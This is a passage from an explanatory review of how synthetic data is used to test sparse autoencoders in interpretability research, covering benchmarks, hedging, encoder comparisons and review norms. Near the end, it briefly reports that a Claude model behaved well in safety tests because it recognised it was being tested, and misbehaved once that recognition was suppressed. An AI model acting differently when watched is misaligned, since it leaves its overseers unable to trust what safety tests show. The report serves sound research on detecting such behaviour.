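They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B at many values of L0. As a separate check, they used sparse probing on more than 100 tasks. Sparse probing trains simple classifiers that can use only a few latents, which should be enough if each latent stands for one concept.

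At low L0, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was high and the probes did badly, as the toy model predicts. The $c_{\text{dec}}$ curve bent sharply at an L0 of around 200, and the probes did best near the same L0. Most of the public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked up have an L0 below 100.

This is good evidence that very low values of L0 do harm, since two quite different measurements agree. The evidence for an L0 of 200 is weaker. In one layer of Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ stays nearly flat over a wide range above the bend, and its minimum falls somewhere in that range. The estimate relies on the bend instead, although in the toy model the minimum marked the true L0. For JumpReLU SAEs, the minimum came at 250–300. There may be no single right value, because at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed cleaner than at 200 while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly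 for ruling out values that are clearly wrong.

To test for hedging, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and trained them on another 250 million tokens. They also continued training a copy without the new latents. If an old latent contains part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. They therefore measured how far the old latents had moved along the new latents' directions and subtracted the movement along random directions.

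The old latents did shift in this way. The effect was largest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer and shrank as dictionaries grew, but was still present at 65,536. In one SAE, a single added latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link style sheets.

The trend with dictionary size is what we would expect from hedging. The absolute amounts are harder to interpret, because random directions are an easy baseline to beat. Both the new latents and the changes in the old ones probably lie along directions in which Gemma's activations vary a lot, so they would overlap somewhat even without hedging.

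Matryoshka SAEs hedge more in their inner dictionaries, which have to reconstruct the activation with few latents. In a toy model with one parent feature and three children, Chanin and colleagues nearly cancelled this effect by giving the inner dictionary a quarter of the usual weight in the loss. On Gemma, they multiplied the weight by a constant factor at each step inward. A factor of about 0.75 beat both the ordinary Matryoshka SAE and a plain SAE on several measures, including sparse probing. A higher factor did better on one related measure, and they could not explain why.

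### Changing one property at a time

Superposition, correlation and hierarchy occur together in a language model, but a synthetic data generator lets a researcher vary each one separately. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied superposition by changing the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. For random directions, the typical similarity between a feature and its closest neighbor is about 0.26 at 256 dimensions and 0.11 at 1,536.

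As the space became more crowded, the SAEs with ordinary encoders explained less of the variance, as expected from a harder problem. The Matching Pursuit SAE, which picks its latents one at a time, explained more, but its MCC and F1 scores fell. It matched the true features less well even though it reconstructed the activations better.

This may be because it chooses latents by how well they fit the remainder. In a crowded space, some latent nearly always fits fairly well, whether or not its feature is present. If the 4,096 latents pointed in random directions, the best-fitting one would remove about 6% of the squared length of an arbitrary remainder in 256 dimensions, but only about 1% in 1,536. An ordinary encoder scores all the latents at once from the original activation, so it doesn't choose latents to fit a remainder.

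On a language model, the same SAE would have looked better at reconstruction. Researchers might have noticed that it did poorly on other measures, but they couldn't have tied this to superposition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more flexible encoders in general may overfit in this way, but they tested only one such encoder, at a single L0 of 25. Superposition also wasn't the only difference in the comparison, because they trained SAEs with fewer dimensions on less data (about 100 million samples at 256 dimensions and 300 million at 1,536). Less training seems unlikely to explain better reconstruction, though.

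The other settings mattered less. Stronger correlations raised explained variance for most designs and slightly lowered F1, which fits the explanation of mixing above. Changing the number of shared factors behind the correlations from 1 to 100 made almost no difference. A deeper hierarchy did not change the ranking either. Matryoshka SAEs still matched the features best, and Matching Pursuit SAEs still had the best reconstruction.

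Surprisingly, the old L1 design had the best MCC of all when feature strengths varied widely, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why.

### Swapping in the true dictionary

An SAE can fail because its decoder has learned the wrong directions or because its encoder picks the wrong latents for a given activation. With synthetic data, researchers can replace either one with a correct or near-ideal version and see whether the failure disappears.

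O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, used this approach to show a limit of the ordinary encoder, which computes one weighted sum per latent and then applies a simple cut-off. They proved that when there are more features than dimensions, no such encoder can recover every sparse combination correctly, even when the activation contains enough information to do so. In tests with 16 features in 8 dimensions, more complex encoders found the active features more accurately with little extra computation.

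Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, reached a different conclusion. They replaced the encoder with FISTA, a standard algorithm that works out the strengths afresh for every activation. Given a dictionary $D$ and an activation $a$, it searches for the strengths $f$ that minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|a - Df\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1.$$

It starts with all strengths at zero. At each step it adjusts them to reduce the reconstruction error, then shrinks them all towards zero, so that small ones become zero. It repeats this until the strengths stop changing. Unlike an SAE's encoder, it can reverse an early mistake.

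Their generator activates up to 10 features per sample, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. They chose the number of dimensions using compressed sensing theory, which describes when sparse signals can be recovered from few measurements. With $k$ active features out of $n$, their tests suggested that recovery needs roughly $2k \ln(n/k)$ dimensions. For 10 active features out of 100, that is 46, and they used 47.

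They then combined dictionaries with methods of finding the strengths. Unlike the MCC used so far, theirs correlates the recovered strengths with the true ones, so it depends on both the SAE's encoder and its decoder.

| Dictionary | Method of finding the strengths | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| True | FISTA | At least 0.95 |
| Learned by an SAE | The SAE's own encoder | About 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by an SAE | FISTA | About the same |
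| Learned by classical dictionary learning | FISTA | About 0.75–0.95 |

The top row shows that the problem is solvable. (The paper's conclusion gives a lower figure, 0.83, but that is still far above the SAEs.) Replacing the dictionary helped a great deal and replacing the encoder barely helped, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the dictionary. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between running FISTA and updating the directions, did much better on small problems. But it also got worse as the number of features grew, with its MCC falling to about 0.3 at 10,000 features.

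The TopK SAE was an exception: with 100 features, its encoder was clearly weaker than its dictionary, as O'Neill and colleagues also found on an even smaller problem. Its directions had an average similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, and FISTA scored about 0.87 using its dictionary. Its own encoder scored only about 0.35–0.45 in a test of the same size, and about half of the latents it activated were wrong.

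The substitution test is sound, but its set-up limits what it shows about SAEs in general. In the small tests, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90% of their latents when only about 10% of the features were active. *Sparse but Wrong* shows that a badly wrong L0 can by itself produce a bad dictionary. The TopK SAE, whose L0 was right by construction, was the one that learned good directions.

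The training sets were also small. The main comparisons used 5,000 samples, so with 5,000 features, each appeared only about 10 times. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried up to 100,000 samples with 100 features, and the SAEs hardly improved, but the toy SAEs in *Sparse but Wrong* were trained on 15 million samples. Every method's failure on large problems may be due as much to too little data as to a weakness in the methods.

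Other synthetic results do support the view that SAEs often learn poor directions. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), at most 3.6% of the true features in any run had their own learned direction with a similarity above 0.95.

On real models, Barin-Pacela and colleagues could compare only the finished methods. They trained classifiers on eight text datasets using the strengths each method produced. On Gemma-2-2B, classical dictionary learning averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a classifier using the raw activations. On Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, the three accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The ranking on Gemma matches the ranking from the synthetic test. But higher accuracy could come from a better dictionary or from better strengths, and only the synthetic test can distinguish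 these explanations.

### Cost, speed and noise

Synthetic tests are also fast enough to repeat. On one H100, a high-end AI chip, the SynthSAEBench generator produces about 300,000 activations per second, or 100 million in about five minutes. Training an SAE on the recommended 200 million samples takes 15–20 minutes, so a researcher could compare five designs, with five training runs of each, in six to eight hours. Generation is slower with more features, and a generator with a million of them produces only about 7,000 activations per second.

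This kind of repetition takes a lot of compute with language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each of their main Gemma SAEs on 500 million tokens, and they studied only a few layers because covering all of them would have taken too much compute. Chanin and colleagues likewise limited their experiments to dictionaries of about 65,000 latents and models of about two billion parameters.

Synthetic scores also vary little between runs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAEs from different random starts at each setting, and for most designs the spread in scores was too small to see on their plots. Language-model metrics are noisier, which makes small improvements harder to detect. But all five runs used the same artificial features, so the scores are repeatable on this generator and could still differ with another set of features.

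## In what ways does synthetic data differ from a real language model?

Every synthetic data generator depends on guesses about how language models represent concepts. Researchers have evidence for a few of these guesses and almost none for others, and changing them can change which SAE design does best.

### Fixed directions

The generators described so far give each feature one fixed direction and make each activation an exact sum of the active features, plus a constant. Some concepts in real models appear to fit this description. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives truth as an example, but also cites findings that don't fit. Language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another, and each circle takes two dimensions. Refusal, the tendency to decline a request, seems to involve several directions, including ones related to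 role-play and hypothetical stories. So-called onion features carry information in the magnitude of the activation as well as its direction.

Circular representations, such as the one for days of the week, are hard to score with MCC. An SAE might learn seven latents, one per day, or four latents that point both ways along the circle's two axes. MCC compares latents with a list of true directions, and it isn't clear whether the list for this concept should have two entries or seven.

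Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mention two broader alternatives to fixed directions. One is that features form manifolds, meaning that a single feature spreads along a curve or surface. The other, the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, is based on how attention layers work. An attention layer averages vectors using positive weights that add up to 1, so the result always lies inside the shape whose corners are those vectors. Under this hypothesis, activations fill solids with many corners, and a concept might correspond to a corner or a region. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add both kinds of geometry to their benchmark, though they expect scoring SAEs on manifolds to be hard.

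Real activations may also be noisy, as Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture suspected in their 2022 report. They also wondered whether a feature might be a spread of similar directions, which a generator could imitate by adding random jitter to the true feature directions. The SynthSAEBench generator adds neither noise nor jitter.

### Random directions

Synthetic data generators usually draw feature directions at random, whatever the features are supposed to mean. In 768 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.03, so "Tuesday" would on average overlap with "Wednesday" no more than with "Arabic script". If a real model spaces the days of the week evenly around a circle, the directions for adjacent days are about 51 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.62.

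The trees in SynthSAEBench do not change this, because a child's direction is unrelated to its parent's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they model no geometry beyond the overlap caused by crowding.

SynthSAEBench tries to make the overlap between its features realistic. By the paper's calculation, even ten trillion random directions in 6,000 dimensions would have a nearest-neighbor similarity below 0.1, compared with about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench-16k. By this measure the benchmark is more crowded than a large language model. But the calculation applies only to random directions. If related concepts cluster together, as the days of the week do, an SAE for a real model has to separate features that are far more alike than any in the benchmark.

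### Firing rates and correlations

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso base their power law on evidence that words and concepts in natural data follow similar laws, but they chose the exponent and the highest and lowest rates themselves. Korznikov and colleagues chose long-tailed rates to match what researchers had seen in practice, citing SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. That evidence describes how often latents fire, and a latent can mix several features or cover only part of one, so the data for testing SAEs partly copy the output of earlier SAEs.

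Correlations between features are even harder to match. Concepts in text clearly occur together, but a researcher would need a list of a model's features before measuring the correlations between them. SynthSAEBench draws its correlations at random, apart from those that come from the trees. Korznikov and colleagues leave correlations out and call it an open question how to include them without arbitrary assumptions.

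Generators also draw each sample independently, while neighboring tokens in a text share a topic and a language. This may matter little for training, since an ordinary SAE processes one token at a time.

### The number of features and the true L0

Researchers can match an SAE to the true number of features and the true L0 in a synthetic test, as Korznikov and colleagues did, but they can't do this for a language model.

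Estimates of the true L0 are rough. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, mentioned a range of 20 to 100 for most models. Joseph Bloom, a developer of the SAE library SAELens, replied that the range was debatable and that the true L0 might be very high. The sharp bend that *Sparse but Wrong* found in Gemma-2-2B, near 200, is also above Burget's range.

The number of features is even less certain. Sharkey and colleagues found no dead latents in their SAEs and took this as very weak evidence that their small language model had more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions. One of them later regretted publishing the figure because readers had taken it too seriously despite the warnings around it.

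Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know how to set the number of features, the strength of the correlations, the amount of hierarchy or the degree of superposition. They think a more important limitation is "unknown unknowns", meaning properties of real networks that nobody has thought to model. A researcher can vary the known settings to see whether a result holds, but can't do the same for a property that is missing from the generator.

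### The first attempt at transfer

Researchers found differences between synthetic and real data as soon as they compared the two. Sharkey and colleagues' small language model did not behave like their synthetic data, and they suspected both problems with training and several properties of their data generator. They had used only two features per dimension and had not tried different levels of correlation. The features' firing rates may have been too even. The feature directions were as likely to have negative entries as positive ones, although the neuron activations they studied in the language model are mostly positive.

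In the online discussion of the report, other researchers asked what justified the generator's assumptions and suggested checking them against the distribution of the model's real activations. One objected that two features per dimension is an easy case. A member of the Conjecture team agreed that features in real networks must interfere much more strongly, and thought this probably explained a lot of the mismatch.

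A researcher at Anthropic, whose team was working on the same method, described a similar problem. On synthetic data, the team's loss curves had clear elbows, which help show when a dictionary is the right size, but the team had found none on real data. The researcher called this one of the important unsolved problems. The team's synthetic features all fired equally often and independently of one another. If a real model has a long tail of ever rarer features, each increase in dictionary size would pick up a few more of them, and the curve might never bend sharply.

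The Conjecture project published a small update in April 2023, using a tiny language model with 16 dimensions in its main activations. Its plots looked much more like the synthetic ones than the earlier plots had. That fits the suspicion that the first SAEs were too small or undertrained, but the tiny model may also have been an easier case.

### How a generator can favor an architecture

Hindupur and colleagues argue that each SAE design works well only for concepts arranged in a particular way. A synthetic test therefore favors a design if the generator arranges its features that way, whether or not language models do the same.

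Their argument starts from where in activation space a latent fires. An ordinary ReLU latent fires when a weighted sum of the activation's entries is above zero:

$$w \cdot x + b > 0$$

A ReLU latent in a sparse autoencoder fires for every activation on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU moves the boundary but keeps it flat. Either kind of latent can single out a concept only if a flat boundary separates the activations that contain the concept from all the others.

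A TopK latent has to compete. In the simplest case, with $k = 1$ and no bias, latent $i$ fires where

$$w_i \cdot x > w_j \cdot x \quad \text{for every other latent } j.$$

Doubling $x$ doubles both sides of the comparison, so which latent wins depends only on the activation's angle, not its length. Each latent therefore fires within a pyramid whose tip is at the origin, and TopK suits concepts that differ in angle. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that are all equally complicated.

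Hindupur and colleagues tested this on clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters close to the origin, where no straight line could separate them from the rest. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on a cluster that a line could separate, but no more than about 0.5 on one that it couldn't. TopK scored about the same on both, but not especially high on either.

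A second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, where the clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. No single $k$ suited all five clusters. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters and performed much better.

Hindupur and colleagues also built an SAE for data of this kind, called SpaDE. It has a prototype point $W_i$ for each latent and measures how far the activation is from each one:

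$$z = \text{Sparsemax}(-\lambda\, d), \qquad d_i = \|x - W_i\|_2^2$$

Sparsemax turns these scores into strengths that are never negative and add up to 1. Prototypes that are too far away get a strength of zero, so the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE's best latents reached an F1 of 1 on both clusters in the two-dimensional test, and it adapted well to the five clusters in the other test.

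These results support the argument partly because they are an example of it. Each sample belongs to exactly one cluster, and the clusters differ by distance, which SpaDE measures. In SynthSAEBench, about 34 features are active at once, and SpaDE might need separate prototypes for many of their combinations. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts, and they don't present SpaDE as the best choice for every setting.

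They also tested trained networks, whose geometry they did not choose. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE's best latents identified parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. In DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE had the best latents for the ten types of image they used. This is stronger evidence than the cluster results, but the labels again favor SpaDE because each word in the grammar has one part of speech and each image has one type.

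The usual generators also favour SAEs in general, because they build an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, just as an SAE's decoder does. Likewise, researchers first tried the Matryoshka SAE on a synthetic tree. That test can show that the design works as intended on trees, but not that language models contain such trees.

Repeated tuning can also overfit an SAE's design to one generator. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Claude combined several changes to an SAE and raised its MCC on SynthSAEBench from 0.78 to 0.84 and its F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, roughly matching the F1 of the supervised probes. The researcher who ran the experiment suspected that much of the gain came from over-optimizing for this generator, and planned to build variants with different properties as a stricter test.

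### One test, opposite results

The share of features an SAE recovers can depend heavily on how the synthetic data is generated. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on two versions of their synthetic data that differed only in how often each feature fired, and the SAEs recovered very different shares of the features.

| Firing rates | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
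| Equal | 99.9% | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| Long-tailed | 43% | 9% | 7% | 7–9% |

With equal rates, TopK found almost every feature, but BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200. A researcher's conclusion about whether SAEs work would therefore have depended on whether they tested only TopK or only the others.

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, came close to the second conclusion. Its main text covered only BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and its abstract stated that SAEs recover only 9% of true features and "fail at their core task". The later version limits the claim to three of four architectures and presents the findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves.

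It's not obvious why TopK did so well. It uses a fixed number of latents for every sample, but the number of active features varies, typically between 15 and 25, because features fire independently. BatchTopK can vary the number of latents per sample, so it should have had a slight advantage.

Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's success is an artifact of the simple synthetic data. TopK had no special advantage on Gemma-2-2B, where SAEs with partly random, frozen weights came close to fully trained ones for TopK and the other designs alike. This explanation is plausible, but the Gemma comparison used proxy metrics, so it can't show whether TopK also recovers more of Gemma's true features.

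Their own results contradict their further argument that more realistic data would only make the task harder, so that a design which fails here has little chance elsewhere. Long-tailed rates, which are more realistic than equal ones, cut TopK's recovery by more than half but raised BatchTopK's from 3 features to 297.

Studies that use the same generator can still disagree. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench and scored them by mean nearest-latent similarity. At an L0 of 20, TopK scored 0.64, JumpReLU 0.44, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31. Matryoshka was also last at an L0 of 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not test TopK, had found Matryoshka better than BatchTopK and JumpReLU.

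Several differences could explain the reversal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched latents to features one to one, and they changed the Matryoshka training loss to revive dead latents, a particular problem for that design at low L0. The dictionaries may also have differed in size. TopK scored 0.83 at an L0 of 100, which is too high for an average over all 16,384 features if the SAE had only the recommended 4,096 latents, so Korznikov and colleagues must have used a larger dictionary or averaged over latents instead.

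### How crowded is the data?

The two generators also differ in how many dimensions they provide relative to the number and sparsity of their features. A rough measure of this is the compressed-sensing estimate that Barin-Pacela and colleagues used. Without its factor of 2, which depends on the data and the method, the estimate compares the number of dimensions with $k \ln(N/k)$, where $k$ of the $N$ features are active.

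For the data of Korznikov and colleagues, with 20 of 3,200 features active, this is $20 \ln(160)$, or about 101, and they used 100 dimensions. For SynthSAEBench-16k, it is about 210, and there are 768 dimensions. The number of dimensions is therefore close to the limit in the first test and more than three times the limit in SynthSAEBench-16k.

Including the factor of 2 would put the first test well past the limit. The theory also assumes that the true dictionary is known, whereas an SAE has to learn it. A single linear readout, which is closer to what an SAE's encoder computes, needs far more dimensions. Shi and colleagues report that the number it needs to read back every combination grows almost as fast as the square of the number of active features.

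TopK scored 99.9%, which means an SAE can learn the directions even in such a crowded space, so the other designs' failures can't be put down to an impossible task. But a test this close to the limit may exaggerate differences between designs that would matter less with more room.

Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension because SAEs for language models often have about 32 latents per dimension. They thought earlier synthetic tests, which had about two features per dimension, were too easy. But at the same ratio, features overlap much more in a small space than in a large one. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the typical similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbor is about 0.36. With 73,728 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, also a ratio of 32, it is about 0.09.

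Whether a real model is more like the crowded generator or the roomy one depends on how many features it has and how many are active at a time, and nobody knows either number. If Gemma-2-2B has a billion features and 50 are active at a time, the yardstick gives about 840, well below the model's 2,304 dimensions. If 200 are active, it gives about 3,100, and the model is more crowded than the data on which three of the four designs failed.

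## Why do reviewers ask for evidence from real models, and how do authors answer?

Some researchers who use artificial data complain that reviewers keep asking for evidence from a real language model. No survey or published count of reviews seems to show how common this is. One author who trains small networks on toy data wrote in an essay that they often hear this demand. This is weak evidence because it is one person's complaint, and an online forum rejected the essay under its rule against AI-written text.

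### What conferences and workshops ask for

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in the field, does not require papers to include tests on real models. ICML (2026) tells reviewers to score each paper on soundness, presentation, significance and originality. A paper is sound if its evidence supports its claims, and ICML asks reviewers to judge this separately from the paper's likely impact.

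A paper with only synthetic tests can therefore score well on soundness if it makes claims only about synthetic data. It may do worse on significance, since few people care about artificial activations for their own sake. If the paper also makes claims about language models, reviewers can fairly object that the evidence doesn't support them. ICML also lists "limited evaluation" among the weaknesses that can hold a solid paper at a "weak accept", 4 out of 6. Reviewers decide whether synthetic data alone is too limited.

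ICML publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but publishes those of rejected papers only if the authors agree. A count of complaints about synthetic data in the published reviews would therefore leave out many papers rejected partly because of such complaints.

Workshop organizers have been more open about what they want. The organizers of the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) acknowledged that people sometimes criticize the field for focusing on cherry-picked toy tasks. They asked whether researchers could show their understanding was correct by doing something useful on a real task, in a "fair fight" with strong simpler methods. They also invited basic science, including on whether activations really are sparse combinations of features. The organizers of the Actionable Interpretability Workshop wanted realistic ways to measure the impact of interpretability on large models.

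Other calls left more room for simple settings. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) lists model performance on simplified or formal languages as a topic. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's organizers welcomed inconclusive work in their *Reminder* (2025), but warned that they would reject papers that downplayed or omitted significant limitations. These calls show what organizers hope to receive, which may differ from what reviewers reward.

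Chanin and Garriga-Alonso presented *Sparse but Wrong*, which combines toy models with experiments on Gemma and Llama, at ICML's main conference in 2026. Their SynthSAEBench paper, which is almost entirely synthetic, appeared at a workshop there. This fits the idea that evidence from real models helps a paper get into the main conference, but the two papers also differ in subject and purpose. SynthSAEBench first came out in February 2026, just after the January deadline, and its authors may never have submitted it to the main conference.

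### Will the result hold in a real model?

The physicist and AI researcher Ziming Liu describes a common objection to toy models. A method that works in a toy model may fail in a real one, and even if it works in both, it may do so for different reasons. As an example of the second problem, Liu's *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026) describes a student who reproduced a puzzling behavior of an image-generating model in a small network trained on two-dimensional points. But it wasn't clear that the two behaviors had the same cause, and the measurement that worked on the small network didn't work on the image model.

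Liu proposes moving from the toy model to the real one by changing one thing at a time. In the student's case, Liu suggested keeping the large network and simplifying only its training data, to ten images, one per class. If a result disappears after a change, the researcher knows to investigate that change.

For SAEs, researchers can easily add correlations to a simple generator, then a hierarchy, then uneven firing rates. Moving from the most elaborate generator to a real language model is a much larger step because it introduces many properties at once, including ones nobody has thought of.

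Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer a different answer, which is that their benchmark reproduces patterns that researchers had already seen in language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs have good latents despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs have the opposite profile.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.
- SAEs detect concepts less well than classifiers trained on labels.
- Raising L0 improves recall and lowers precision.

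Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that performance on SynthSAEBench transfers to SAEs trained on language models. The last two patterns are weak support for this, since they would probably appear in almost any data. A classifier trained on the true labels should beat an SAE trained without them, and a latent that fires more often will usually produce more true positives and more false positives. The rankings of the SAE designs are better evidence because they could easily have come out differently. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso knew the rankings on language models before they published the benchmark, so matching them is weaker evidence than predicting them would have been.

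### Who chose the generator?

People who propose a new SAE usually also choose the data for its synthetic test. Hindupur and colleagues showed that each design suits a particular arrangement of concepts, so authors can favor their own design without intending to.

A standard benchmark reduces this problem because researchers no longer design the test data for their own methods, but the benchmark's designers still have to choose what the data includes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included correlation and hierarchy in SynthSAEBench because earlier studies, several of them their own, had found that these properties cause hedging and absorption. An autoencoder design that fixes those two faults should do well on the benchmark, even if other faults matter more in language models.

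Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the generator's settings, and Matryoshka SAEs still had the best latents in most of the variants. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one lucky choice of settings. But varying the settings can't rule out a bias that all the variants share, such as giving every feature a fixed direction.

How much the choice of generator matters also depends on the result. When a method wins on data its authors designed, the choice of data may explain the win. A failure on data designed to suit the method is more convincing, because that choice can't explain it. But critics of SAEs also choose their data, and may choose a generator that is harder for SAEs than any real model.

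### Tests that are too small or too different

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench because they found earlier synthetic tests too small and too varied. Some of those tests had fewer than ten independent features.

How large a test needs to be depends on the claim. Two features are enough to show how the usual loss can favor a wrong latent, and a reader can check the arithmetic by hand. Showing that one design generally beats another requires a much larger test, because the ranking may depend on the number of features, how often they fire and how much they overlap.

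A shared generator does not guarantee agreement either, since Korznikov and colleagues ranked Matryoshka SAEs in the opposite way to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. A benchmark also has to standardize how researchers train and score their SAEs.

### Is the method useful?

Other critics care mainly about whether an SAE is useful, rather than whether it finds the true features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue that because nobody knows a language model's true concepts, researchers could instead test whether SAEs beat existing methods on practical tasks. They used SAE latents to detect concepts under four difficult conditions: little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAEs had no consistent advantage over simpler methods.

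Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar view after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team writes that they made slow progress because they judged SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Lower error was better, but the team couldn't tell what it would let them do with an SAE. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected classifiers built from a few latents to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

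The team now recommends proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that track progress towards a goal researchers can't yet test directly. Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior in safety tests because it often recognized that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Nanda points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the method was very simple and that only recent, more capable models made the problem possible to study.

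Others had made similar appeals. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* criticizes "streetlight interpretability", the study of hand-picked, convenient models and tasks, and warns that methods developed this way may not keep up with the most advanced AI. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, urges researchers to study problems that matter, not only toy problems chosen to illustrate a method.

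An SAE paper can use real activations throughout and still provide no evidence that the SAE is useful. The scores that disappointed DeepMind's team came from real language models, so these arguments do not simply favor real over synthetic data.

One answer is that the negative results test SAEs on the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs may be poor tools for acting on concepts a researcher already has in mind, but good ones for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. Nanda agrees on both points. If discovery is the goal, synthetic tests are more relevant than they first appear, because the SAE receives no labels and the researcher can count the features it failed to find. Researchers can't do this count in a real language model because they have no list of the features the SAE should have found.

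Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also defend synthetic tests as a way to find out why SAEs do badly on practical tasks. They see a first step towards a better design in reproducing the SAEs' weak detection of concepts on synthetic data, where they can see which latents are wrong. Their case would be stronger if someone used such a diagnosis to build an SAE that did better on a practical task.

In a comment on the DeepMind post, one researcher defended such work more broadly as basic science, arguing that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. DeepMind's team accepts curiosity-driven work, but Nanda suggests pursuing it for about two weeks and then looking for an objective task to check whether it has made progress. The debate between this pragmatic approach and more ambitious attempts to understand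 models is unsettled, and Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the 2026 ICML workshop partly around it (*Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*).

### The lower-bound argument

The main argument for SynthSAEBench is that an SAE design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. SAEs assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, which is true by construction in the benchmark but may be only roughly true in a real model. This argument does not require the data to be fully realistic, and it is why Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a "controlled lower-bound test."

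The argument treats the synthetic test as the easier one. If $E$ is the error of an SAE design, such as one minus its F1 score, the argument needs

$$E_{\text{real}} \ge E_{\text{synthetic}}.$$

If this holds, a large error on synthetic data guarantees a large error on a real model, but the error on a real model could still be large when the error on synthetic data is small.

This supports rejecting bad designs but not ranking the rest. Suppose design A has an F1 of 0.9 on synthetic data and design B has 0.8. Those scores are upper limits for a real model, where A might score 0.5 and B 0.7. Researchers who use the benchmark to choose between two designs need separate evidence that its rankings match those on language models.

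The argument also depends on what counts as failure. The best SAE on SynthSAEBench reached an F1 of 0.88, well short of perfect. But an SAE of this design might still be very useful on a language model, even if 0.88 were the highest F1 it could reach there.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that the bottleneck is in SAEs and their training, because SAEs struggle even when the features are fixed directions. They are disputing the explanation, sometimes given for SAEs' failures on language models, that features in those models aren't really fixed directions. Their results do show that SAEs have problems of their own, but language models could also have features that aren't fixed directions, and this could make SAEs do even worse. A test in which every feature has a fixed direction can't measure that extra harm.

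### Why failure may transfer better than success

In practice, nobody can be sure that a synthetic test is easier than a real model. Even so, failure can be more informative than success. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 SAE designs would work on real models. Nearly all of those 300 pass a fairly easy synthetic test, and so do many of the others:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 300 designs that work on real models | 285 | 15 |
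| 700 designs that don't | 420 | 280 |
| Share of the column that works | 40% | 5% |

In this invented example, passing the test raises a design's chance of working on real models only from 30% to 40%, while failing lowers it to 5%, because good designs rarely fail. If the test also had some unrealistic difficulty and only 180 of the 300 good designs passed, 30% of designs would work in both the passing and failing groups, so the test would not help predict which designs work.

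There is also reason to expect some failures on synthetic data to transfer to real models, because a failure may have only one or two causes, while a success may depend on every assumption in the generator. Hedging, for example, needs only a dictionary with fewer latents than features and some correlation between the features. Chanin and colleagues say that both conditions almost certainly hold for SAEs trained on language models. If so, it matters less that their toy model was unrealistic in other ways.

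This argument is better than the general one about difficulty because it identifies the conditions that produce the fault, so researchers can look for them. It can still fail if something in a real model counteracts the fault or makes it too small to matter. The experiments that looked for hedging in Gemma therefore add a lot to the toy results.

### When the synthetic test is not easier

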